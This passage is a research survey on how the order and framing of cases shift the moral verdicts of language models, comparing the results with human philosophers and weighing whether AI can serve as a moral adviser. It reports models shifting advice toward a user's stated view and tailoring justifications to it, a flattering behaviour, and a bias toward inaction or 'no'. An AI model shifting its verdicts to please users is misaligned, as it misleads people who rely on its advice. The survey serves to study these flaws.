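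An adviser who follows precedent can say so, as when the ethicist tells the second family that she is following Monday's decision. The family can then ask whether the cases are alike or whether Monday's decision was sound. If Schwitzgebel is right that philosophers largely don't know which of their views are unstable, the philosophers in the experiments could hardly have cited the first case as a precedent for the second.

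## How order changes the moral verdicts of language models

A hospital could also put its cases to a language model, one after another in a single conversation. When the second family's request arrives on Thursday, Monday's case and the model's answer are still in the context, much as Push was fresh in Ruth's mind when she read Switch. The experiment most like those on philosophers would test whether the earlier case changes the model's verdict on the later one. Researchers have more often tested other changes in order, such as which answer option comes first, or whether a user gives the reasons for an act before the reasons against it.

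### Which option comes first

The Moral Machine experiment asked the public how a self-driving car with failed brakes should choose between two groups of people. Takemoto later gave language models similar scenarios and reported that they mostly shared human preferences, such as saving the larger group. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the test and changed only the presentation of the scenarios.

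Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. In one variant, Oh and Demberg swapped the labels and left the outcomes in place. In another, they put the second outcome first and kept the labels in their usual order. They also tried trivial changes, such as putting two vertical bars between the instructions and the cases. A model that chooses by content should pick the same outcome each time. The table shows how often four open models picked a different one.

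| Model | Labels swapped | Outcomes swapped | Vertical bars added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 52% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 78% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 43% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 19% | 11% |

Mistral's choices depended mostly on the outcomes' position. Relabelling the outcomes changed one answer in ten, but moving them changed almost eight in ten. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four, was more sensitive to the labels. The last column is a useful comparison because the models' answers were partly random, so some would have changed even with the same prompt. Two vertical bars accompanied changes in 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, so position can't explain all of the 19% that changed when the outcomes swapped places.

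A model's preference for one position can also look like a moral preference. In Takemoto's scenarios, the outcome that spared more people appeared as Case 1 three times as often as it did as Case 2, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favor saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg balanced the order, one small model chose Case 2 in 99% of scenarios, while Llama 3.1 70B chose each case about equally often. These models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence about how to test a model than about how current models behave.

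In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty moral dilemmas, in about 1.35 million trials. He ran the models in 23 configurations that differed in how much reasoning he requested. Each dilemma includes an option that breaks a moral rule for the greater good, such as sacrificing one person to save several. A model that judges this option acceptable should answer "yes" when asked if it approves and "no" when asked if it opposes. Many models gave the same answer to both questions. They may have been biased toward the word "yes" or "no", or toward whichever answer was listed first or last.

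Huang separated these possibilities by asking both questions with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. For each printed order, he took the probability that the model endorsed the rule-breaking course when endorsing it meant "yes", and subtracted the probability when endorsing it meant "no". A model with a settled view scores zero. If the score is d₁ with "yes" first and d₂ with "no" first, then

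- the effect of the word is (d₁ + d₂)/2
- the effect of position is (d₁ − d₂)/2.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the effect of the word was −0.70 and the effect of position was −0.21, which implies scores of −0.91 with "yes" first and −0.49 with "no" first. The model favoured "no" and whichever answer came last, so the two effects added up when "no" came last and partly cancelled out when it came first.

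The position effect was usually smaller than this, and its direction varied. With yes-or-no answers, both Gemini models leaned towards the first option, while the Claude models with a sizeable effect leaned towards the last. With other labels, such as A and B, the same model could lean the other way. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the effect of the word in place.

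Shuffling the options can also miss a larger problem, a bias towards the affirmative verdict, whatever it affirms. GPT-5.6 Luna, with no reasoning requested, scored close to zero (−0.08) on the usual comparison of flipped questions. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced everything else, he found a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. Such a model can lean towards approving of an act in reply to one question and towards opposing it in reply to another, even when the order of the options has no effect.

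Despite these effects, most of the models had fairly stable views. Huang also asked the models for ratings on several scales and, separately, for decisions in their own words, which two other models then recorded. Both recording models found a clear decision in 97.5% of the free-text answers, and they never recorded opposite ones. The decisions agreed well with the ratings (the median correlation was 0.87). The effects of word and position were largest in dilemmas where a model's ratings put it near the borderline, so a test that uses only easy cases could make a susceptible model look steady.

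Much of what looks like an unstable moral view in such tests thus comes from the required answer format. Huang posed every question in a new session, so no model had an earlier dilemma in its context.

### The order of reasons within one case

The largest experiment on within-case order effects is reported in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026), mainly from Google DeepMind. The researchers simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma. Half of the 200 dilemmas came from everyday life and half were about decisions an AI agent might face. In one dilemma, the user is buying supplies for a charity event on a small budget and learns that the cheap goods come from sweatshops. Every dilemma includes one reason for the proposed act (the pro) and one against it (the con).

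The simulated user gave the pro first in half the conversations and the con first in the other half. The user gave both reasons in one message or spread them over two, and always ended by asking, "So what do I do?" When the reasons came in separate messages, the model replied to the first before it received the second. The researchers also varied whether the user stated a view, and whether the user later added a relevant fact or an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather. With these variations, each of the four models took part in 12,000 conversations.

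Another copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro read each reply and rated the advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample of replies, this rater gave exactly the same rating as human raters 86% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 94% of the time.

Changing the order of the pro and the con reversed the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 22.3%. Spreading the reasons over two messages instead of one reversed the advice in 10% to 24% of cases. On average, the reason that came last had more influence.

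That average effect depended on how the user delivered the reasons. Tennant and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each language model's ratings. The table uses their estimates to show how many times greater the odds of more favourable advice were when the pro came last than when the con came last. A value of 1 would mean that order made no difference.

| Model | Reasons in separate messages | Reasons in one message |
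|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.66 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.64 | 1.04 |

The order effect was statistically significant in every model when the pro and con came in separate messages, but in none when they came in a single message. In Claude Opus 4.6, nearly all of the effect came from conversations where the con arrived last. Putting the con in a later message made the model's advice less favourable than giving both reasons together, but putting the pro in a later message hardly changed it. In Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, both the pro and the con had more influence when they came in a later message.

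The percentages of reversed advice are harder to interpret than these averages, because Tennant and colleagues don't report how often a model's advice changed when they repeated the same prompt. They fixed the random seed and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. But they acknowledge that commercial models can still answer the same prompt differently, and say that cost kept them from collecting more seeds. Some of the 13% to 22% would presumably have reversed even if the order had stayed the same. Mistakes by the rating model could also add to the total. Random variation can't easily explain why the advice moved towards the last reason in all four models, so the evidence for an order effect is good, even though it is uncertain how many verdicts the effect reverses.

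Tennant and colleagues wanted dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, and Huang's results suggest that models are easiest to shift when they are close to undecided. So verdicts would probably reverse less often in response to ordinary requests for advice.

Tennant and colleagues regard the order of the reasons as morally irrelevant. They compare a model whose verdict depends on the order to one that gets 4 for 3 + 1 but 5 for 1 + 3. The comparison works best when both reasons arrive in one message, but in that case order made no detectable difference on average. When a user hears the advice and then raises a reason against it, the timing may carry information. Someone who is told to buy the cheap goods and replies that they come from sweatshops might be objecting to the advice or admitting what bothers her most. Tennant and colleagues mention in passing that a user might raise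 later considerations to persuade the model.

The models may have been responding to what a late reason suggests about the user, which could be reasonable or could be a way of telling users what they want to hear. When the simulated user stated a view outright, both Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro shifted their advice towards it, by up to 6.5% of the scale on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. But Claude's advice also depended on order, so telling users what they want to hear is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The irrelevant remarks made no practical difference to any of the models.

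### Evidence of guilt and innocence

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with people on simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case has one part that suggests guilt and another that suggests innocence, and the researchers presented the two parts in both orders. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The human ratings came from an earlier experiment with Polish judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and lay people. Whether someone committed a crime is mainly a factual question, so this experiment tests how models combine evidence, and its results may not hold for moral verdicts.

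Half the time, models and people also gave a rating after reading the first part. The table shows how many points higher the final guilt rating was when the incriminating part came last than when it came first.

| Judge | Final rating only | Earlier rating after the first part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Human participants | 0.84 | 1.77 |

The evidence that came last had more influence on both models and on the human participants. GPT-4o was about as sensitive to order as the participants, or slightly more so, and GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive. GPT-5.2's gap of 0.23 between the two orders is small enough that part of it could reflect a slightly different mix of cases in each order, since the computer assigned cases at random. Its order effect was still statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for differences between cases.

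Random variation in the models' answers is less of a concern in the experiment by Bessis and colleagues than in the one by Tennant and colleagues. Bessis and colleagues ran each model 720 times, or roughly 30 times for every combination of case, order and rating procedure, and compared the averages. The averages barely changed when they made the models' output less random. A defendant would care how often the verdict in a single run would have switched between guilty and innocent, but their figures don't show this.

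The order effect was larger in both models and in people when they had given an earlier rating, which fits the finding that order mattered more when a model had already replied to one of the reasons. A wish to seem consistent would have had the opposite effect, by keeping the final rating close to the first. In people, giving an earlier rating made the final rating more extreme in the direction of the last evidence. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating of guilt in both orders, by 0.70 points when the exonerating part came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating part did. Similar order effects in a person and a model can therefore have different causes.

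Asking GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the order effect by about a third of a point but didn't remove it. Telling it to act as a legal expert or to be ready to justify its answer made no reliable difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman likewise found that asking philosophers to reflect didn't stop the order of the cases from affecting their judgments.

### Earlier cases in the same conversation

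Companies that use models to judge many items often do so in a single conversation, because it is cheaper than starting a new one for each item. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a run of earlier answers affects the next one. He made 84,088 calls to twelve models, which decided whether computer code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate for a forum, and whether a meal was healthy.

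Each item appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. In some of these histories 90% of the answers were "no", in others 90% were "yes", and in the rest the two were equally common. Because a model sometimes answers the same item differently when asked again, Temkit ran every condition ten times and compared how often the model said "no" with and without a history. In a pilot, about 96% of a model's answers to an item shown alone matched its most common answer to that item.

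A history of one-sided answers changed the probability of an answer by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, and the position of the one-sided run in a long conversation made no difference. Items on which a model's answers already varied shifted about twice as much, in standardised terms, as items on which it always gave the same answer. Histories full of "no" had more effect than histories full of "yes". The effect in GPT-5.2 was about half as large as in the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano.

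Temkit describes the effect as a pull towards the earlier answers, but his figures leave some doubt about its direction. He defines a positive score as a shift towards the earlier answers and a negative score as a shift away from them, yet the average score he reports is negative. The minus sign may be a mistake, in which case his description stands. If the sign and the definition are both right, the models were shifting away from their earlier answers, a little like the people who judged the apprentice's killers more harshly after reading the more acceptable captain case.

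The size of the effect is also uncertain. Temkit could not classify 7% of the answers as "yes" or "no", and the effect almost disappears under the least favourable assumption about them. The study is a single-author preprint. Of its three tasks, moderating comments is the closest to moral judgment, but the evidence for an effect was weakest on that task, with a confidence interval that just reached zero.

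Comparing verdicts on an item alone and after other items resembles the test for a single-case shift in the philosophers' experiments, where people judged Switch either first or after Push. But Push is one case closely related to Switch, whereas Temkit's histories contained at least five assorted items. Having rejected nine bad pieces of code gives a model little evidence about whether the tenth is good, though it may indicate how strict a reviewer the user wants.

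Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, used cases that are more alike. Two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has a history of drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet that may have contributed to the illness. The model can give the kidney to either patient or decide at random. In the main experiment, each model answered every version of this story in a single conversation, as the human participants in the original study had done. Across 19 configurations of twelve models, the models chose the random option 83% of the time. The figure fell to 64% when the researchers asked each question in a fresh session.

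This drop of 19 points is much larger than Temkit's average, and it occurred in a clearly moral decision. It may be the best available evidence that earlier cases change a model's moral verdicts. But a fresh session removed both the earlier stories and the other questions about the same story, including who was responsible for the illness. Either could have made the models more likely to decide at random. To separate their effects, researchers would have to keep the questions about one patient together and start a new session for the next patient.

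If the earlier stories were responsible, the models might have been repeating a pattern, or they might have been treating like cases alike. After a model has decided at random between a smoker and a non-smoker, consistency would require some reason for treating a heavy drinker differently. Hosseini and colleagues suggest only that the accumulated context reinforced the tendency to randomise. They ran this comparison to check their main finding, which held in both formats. The models assigned patients about as much blame for unhealthy behaviour as people did, but mostly did not use that blame to decide who got the kidney.

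### Switch and Push in both orders

No published experiment appears to have given current models Switch and Push in the same conversation while varying which came first. This would be the direct counterpart of the philosophers' experiment, and it would be cheap to run.

The other findings don't support a confident prediction of the result. If a model's earlier answers pull its next one towards them, as Temkit believes, it should judge Switch more harshly after condemning Push, and Push more leniently after approving of Switch. People show the second effect much less. If the shift instead depends on how firmly the model leans towards a verdict in each case, as Huang's results suggest, a model that firmly condemns Push and is unsure about Switch would shift mainly on Switch, and the asymmetry found in people could reappear.

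A third possibility is that order would not affect the verdicts. The models' training text probably includes a lot about the trolley problem, so a model might repeat the usual pair of verdicts whichever case came first. But most of the philosophers in the 2015 experiment also knew the trolley problem, and order still affected their verdicts.

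## Whether the argument carries over to AI judges

For a language model, premise 1 is the claim that order shifts its verdicts as much as it shifts people's. In the closest comparison so far, an experiment by Bessis and colleagues on Polish criminal cases, order shifted GPT-4o's ratings about as much as people's, and GPT-5.2's much less. Premise 1 can therefore be true of one model but not its successor, so a critic has to repeat the experiment for each new model.

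### Models compared with people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on influences other than order. The first study gave 22 dilemmas to a range of models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Two further studies used samples of 474 and 491 people. In moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning they more often preferred inaction to action. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", while people did not.

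404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also "no" when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. Its advice then depends on how the question is worded. Cheung and colleagues concluded that both biases probably came from the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot.

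They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, all now old models. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) followed up in *OMIT the Action*, testing eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to, and the model is asked whether the driver should. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects, and the model is asked whether the driver should stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and "yes" both times as action bias. The table shows five of their models.

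| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In all three families where Lee and colleagues tested two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. But Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias of the eight models and the most action bias, so a low score on one bias doesn't show that a model ignores the framing. The omission figures would also be lower for scenarios in general, because Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when it imitated five different moral theories. Omission bias averaged about 30% on these, compared with about 17% on scenarios drawn at random from the full pool.

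No people took part in this experiment, and most of the eight models were small or old. It shows that the bias persists in some later models, but not that current models are still more biased than people. It is also debatable whether omission bias is a fault. Someone who thinks it is worse to cause a death than to allow one might refuse both to order the deer's death and to stop the friend, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that acting is morally better than not acting. This defence doesn't apply to a lean towards the word "no", which Huang also found in some newer models.

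### Starting each case afresh

Ruth can't forget Push, but anyone who consults a model can open a new session for each case, which rules out any order effect between cases. The model may still give different verdicts on the same case, though. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that when researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in a case like Switch, it answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer otherwise. If two people each got a clear answer, the chance that they got opposite ones was about 49%. In a case like Push, the same model answered "no" 89% of the time and never answered "yes". So two families who make identical requests in separate sessions could get opposite advice purely by chance.

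Isolating the cases also has a drawback. Suppose that on Monday a family mentions that the patient once told a nurse what treatment he would want. A human ethicist will remember on Thursday to ask whether the second patient told anyone. A model in a new session won't remember Monday's case, and it can't check whether it is treating the two families alike. The hospital could paste Monday's case and verdict into Thursday's prompt, but then the verdict might sway the model for no good reason. The hospital might do better to pass on the lesson without the verdict, by adding "ask whether the patient told any staff what he wanted" to every later prompt.

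Another case may help more if the model considers it before answering. Lee and colleagues tried four ways of reducing omission bias. Asking a model to reason step by step or to state a moral principle before answering reduced it on average, but both also increased action bias. Omission bias got worse when models gave a tentative answer, imagined the same scenario with the default reversed, and then answered again. Asking for the strongest case against the tentative answer also made it worse. They suggest that a model that has already leaned towards inaction may rationalise it. If so, a model should look at Switch and Push together before giving a verdict on either.

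### Pooling answers over several orders

Another remedy is to run the cases in every order and average the answers. Two cases take two runs, but five take 120 and ten take over 3.6 million, so in practice people would have to sample the orders.

Averaging a model's answers over both orders can remove a simple bias completely. Suppose a model picks act X as the worse of two acts with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.3 when X comes second. If coming first adds 0.3 to either act's chances, the model would pick X with probability 0.6 without the bias, which is also the average. But a second model that picks X with probability 0.62 in one order and 0.58 in the other has the same average. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has a slight but steady preference for X, like the second, or answers largely by position, like the first.

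Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested what pooling can conceal. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The seven principles form 21 pairs. Each pair appeared at six levels of severity and in both orders, so each model produced twelve sets of 21 choices.

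Wasson and colleagues then asked whether each set of choices was consistent with a ranking. If a model judges harm worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than disloyalty, it should also judge harm worse than disloyalty. If it instead judges disloyalty worse than harm, no ranking can represent its choices. They read the probability that each model assigned to its two possible answers, "1" and "2", rather than sampling answers. They report that an identical prompt returns identical values, so variation between repeated runs can't explain their results.

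In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a ranking in which it picked the higher-ranked wrong as worse with a probability of at least 0.5. Only 8 sets fitted one when the required probability was 0.9. Reversing the pairs changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In two of the other four, the choices formed the same cycle in both orders instead of a ranking. In the remaining two, both from GPT-5.2, the ranking stayed the same.

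Some of the 26 changes were small. At the highest level of severity, GPT-5.2 only swapped authority and sanctity, which were adjacent in its ranking. But Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok each produced a ranking that turned upside down when the pairs were reversed, except for two neighbouring principles. A model that always chose the first description would reverse its ranking completely, so position probably decided most of these choices. Premise 2 applies most clearly to option-position effects like this one.

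When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models had an orderly ranking. All four put violations of physical care first and disloyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the model's twelve sets. Wasson and colleagues include GPT-5.2 in this criticism, but in their results it gave its pooled ranking in both orders at one level of severity.

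An invented example shows how averaging can produce a ranking that neither set contains. Each figure is the probability that a model picks the first-named of two wrongs as the worse one.

| Comparison | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm worse than unfairness | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Unfairness worse than disloyalty | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Harm worse than disloyalty | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

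In set 1, harm is worse than unfairness, unfairness is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty is worse than harm, which is circular. Set 2 reverses each comparison, so it is circular too. The averages are not circular: harm is worst, followed by unfairness and then disloyalty.

This counts against pooling in general more than against pooling over orders. Wasson and colleagues averaged over the two orders and the six levels of severity together, and each level described different acts. A thoughtful person might also rank the principles differently when the acts are different. Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities, so somebody could average over the two orders alone and see how much of the problem remains. The pooled rankings may agree at their two ends because the models responded to differences in severity. Human raters had judged the violations of physical care more severe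 than the acts of disloyalty at every level.

The models also answered without reasoning first, because the method works only on the first word of the answer. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly.

Pooling a model's answers over different orders removes the order effect if the model has an underlying view that position only distorts. If the answers depend almost entirely on position, pooling hides the problem instead. Reporting the answers for each order alongside the average would usually show which is the case. Pooling does not remove a bias that is the same in every order, such as a preference for inaction. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

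### Why good ratings don't establish expertise

Premise 4 requires an expert to be more reliable than ordinary people, and some of the best-known evidence for models comes from ratings. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues found that people rated a model's moral advice higher than a newspaper ethicist's. Maximilian Maier, one of Cheung's co-authors, mentions this kind of result as a reason for caution in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, because models are good at giving superficially compelling answers.

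As its title indicates, Dillion's study measured perceived expertise. Raters could judge whether the advice was clear, tactful and thoughtful, but with no answer key, they could judge whether it was correct only by their own moral views. If most of them are wrong about a question, an adviser who shares their mistake will get better ratings than one who doesn't. They also didn't see what advice a model would have given if the prompt had been ordered differently. In one session a model could argue well that flipping the switch is permissible, and in another that it is wrong. Both answers might get high ratings, though at most one of them is correct.

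Ratings can also depend on who people think wrote the answer. *A moral Turing test* describes an experiment where 153 people read moral judgments from humans and from two early GPT-3.5 models and guessed which were which. According to its subtitle, both the source and people's beliefs about the source influenced whether they agreed with a judgment.

How well models do also depends on the kind of case. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked 590 people to compare answers to twelve published dilemmas. The answers came from six models and from lay people, and the researchers had picked the best lay answer for each dilemma. No model did significantly worse than the lay answers on any of five aspects of moral reasoning, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. Its largest advantage was in identifying the morally important features, and the researchers estimated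 that people would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. In a second experiment, they wrote new scenarios that mixed the important features with irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the important ones. A patient's hospital file is more like these scenarios than like a published dilemma.

Kilov and colleagues also reject agreement with popular verdicts as a measure of competence. They argue by analogy that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions wouldn't be good at mathematics, because it would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

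### Performance, competence and reasons

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues draw a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them in response to the relevant moral considerations. A model that had memorised the usual verdicts on Switch and Push would perform well on those cases without being competent.

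Competence in this sense differs from moral expertise, which depends only on how often the verdicts are correct. The two are connected because a hospital needs verdicts on patients nobody has written about. Memorised verdicts don't help with these new cases, but a judge who responds to the right considerations has some chance of getting them right.

Experiments on order can test a model's competence without anyone knowing the correct verdicts. Tennant and colleagues, who include Haas, reason that if a model changes its verdict when only the order of the considerations changes, something other than those considerations decided it. As with premise 3, the extent matters, because a model whose verdicts depend on order only in close cases is still competent, though imperfectly. Tennant and colleagues also found that models adapted both their verdicts and their justifications to a user's stated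 view, so someone reading a single conversation would see only a plausible argument.

That makes justifications worth testing too. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one assessed the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid online workers. In 33 papers, the researchers asked the models for justifications, but none of the papers investigated whether the verdicts were based on those justifications.

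Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to assess reasoning instead of accuracy, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. They would look for a judge who stays within an acceptable range of verdicts, can give adequate reasons for them, is consistent across morally similar situations, and makes only reasonable mistakes. Ruth's and Daniel's verdicts on Switch are probably both within the acceptable range. But a model that gives Ruth's verdict in one session and Daniel's in the next would still fail the consistency requirement, which Snoswell and colleagues value partly because it lets other people predict what a judge will do. Their standard is easier to meet than the one in premise 4, because an adviser can be reasonable in all these ways without being right more often than the people she advises.

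### How far to rely on an AI judge

A defender of limited reliance can say that a model's inconsistencies are much easier to find than a philosopher's. A hospital can give a model the same case in several new sessions, changing the order of the considerations and asking the question in opposite wordings. If the answers agree, the staff know that none of these changes decided the verdict. If the answers differ, the staff should set the verdict aside, and Huang's results suggest that the case is probably close. The staff can also ask the model what they have overlooked and check its suggestions themselves. They would treat its verdict as one opinion among several and never act on it alone.

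An opponent can reply that hardly anyone uses models so carefully. Most people ask once, in whatever order things occur to them, and often in the middle of a long conversation. Even with the careful procedure, a model may give the same wrong answer every time because it is biased toward inaction or has missed something in the patient's file. A widely used model can also mislead many more people in the same direction than a philosopher whom only a few consult. Nobody has shown that models' verdicts are correct more often than philosophers' verdicts.

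Order effects support the opponent's objection to relying on a single answer. They are a much weaker objection to the careful procedure, which is designed to detect them, and the staff can use them to decide which verdicts to set aside. The opponent's other points don't depend on order effects. A model that gave the same verdicts in every order could still overlook what matters in a patient's file, and its users would still need evidence that its verdicts were more reliable than their own.

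## What a fair order test would measure

A judge who calls every act permissible gives the same verdicts in any order. She permits flipping the switch, pushing the heavy man and torturing a child, whichever case she reads first, so order invariance is not enough to make a judge reliable. A fair test has to distinguish this judge from one who is consistent because she responds to what matters in each case.

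### Steadiness without sensitivity

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem for language models used as judges by defining two measures. Invariance is the probability that a verdict stays the same after a change that doesn't affect which verdict is correct. Sensitivity is the probability that the verdict changes when the correct verdict changes. The judge who always answers "permissible" scores 1 for invariance and 0 for sensitivity. A judge who reverses his verdict whenever anything changes scores 0 for invariance and 1 for sensitivity. Both judges average 0.5, so the average doesn't distinguish them.

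In practice, too, a judge can score high on invariance and low on sensitivity. Chen and colleagues asked seven models whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims, for example by extending a result from one basin to all basins. At settings that kept invariance at 0.90 or higher, the models scored 0.945 on invariance and 0.319 on sensitivity, meaning they changed their verdict after fewer than a third of the edits that should have changed it. Sensitivity might be quite different for moral cases.

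Other kinds of consistency have the same limitation. A model that always prefers the first of two answers will give the same verdict every time the same prompt is run. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found two models that partly fit this description. Both had a repeat-run reliability above 0.95, yet one of them, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position about 69% of the time. An orderly ranking of wrongs isn't sufficient either, as Wasson and colleagues point out about their own test, which a model that ranked wrongs alphabetically would pass.

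### Training a model to be consistent

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, show that training can make a model's judgments less dependent on the order in which it reads the arguments without making those judgments better. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had a small Gemma model write eight arguments about each of 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. The model argued from an assigned ethical standpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and the training rewarded those it preferred. The researchers hoped that learning to argue better would also make the model a better judge.

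They tested the model on other material before and after training. The first row below shows how often its verdict on an ambiguous scenario changed when they reversed the options. The second shows how often it sided with the narrator in both versions of an everyday conflict, one told by each party.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
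| Sides with the narrator in both versions | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model also hedged much less. Users would have received more decisive and consistent advice, but the model still agreed with whoever was telling the story in almost half of the conflicts.

The drop in accuracy is small, and the evidence about framing is rough. The model scored its own replies for framing. When a larger Gemma model rescored them, the rates were far higher (54.3% before training and 58.6% after), though the change was in the same direction. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model, once in each configuration. Their results best support the modest claim that the rate of changed verdicts halved while none of the other three measures clearly improved. The gain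 in consistency was also specific to the task. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt made the untrained model even steadier, cutting its rate of changed verdicts to 2.1%. But it also called 32 of 587 easy scenarios irresolvable, up from 5 without examples. With randomly chosen examples, the rate of changed verdicts was 4.3%, and the model called 103 of the easy scenarios irresolvable. A model that answers "irresolvable" in both orders becomes more consistent in the same way as the judge who permits everything.

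### When a verdict ought to stay the same

It is fair to require the same verdict after a change only if the change doesn't alter the correct verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) distinguish changes that preserve a dilemma from changes that add to it in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote the posts in various ways, and four other models decided who was at fault.

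| Kind of change | Example | Effect on the dilemma | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | Adding a sentence about the weather | Preserves it | 7.5% |
| Point of view | Retelling the post in the third person | Preserves it | 24.3% |
| Persuasion | Adding "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | Adds to it | 10.8% |

A narrator who admits to a pattern of behaviour gives the judge evidence, so the judge may be right to blame him more. It is less clear whether other additions count as evidence. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When his closing question was replaced with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. His confidence doesn't change what he did, but it might suggest something about his attitude to her.

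The large effect of point of view (24.3%) is also open to question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story can change how intentional an act seems, or how close the reader feels to the people in it. They also gave the models different instructions and answer labels for the retold posts. In a separate comparison on unaltered posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models had to give the explanation before the verdict. Part of the 24.3% may therefore come from the different instructions and labels. A test of order should keep the instructions and answer format the same.

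Chen and colleagues note that altering two words can change the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not. They had human annotators decide which edits should matter, and required at least 75% agreement. Researchers studying order effects could likewise ask people outside the experiment to decide in advance which earlier cases are relevant to which later ones.

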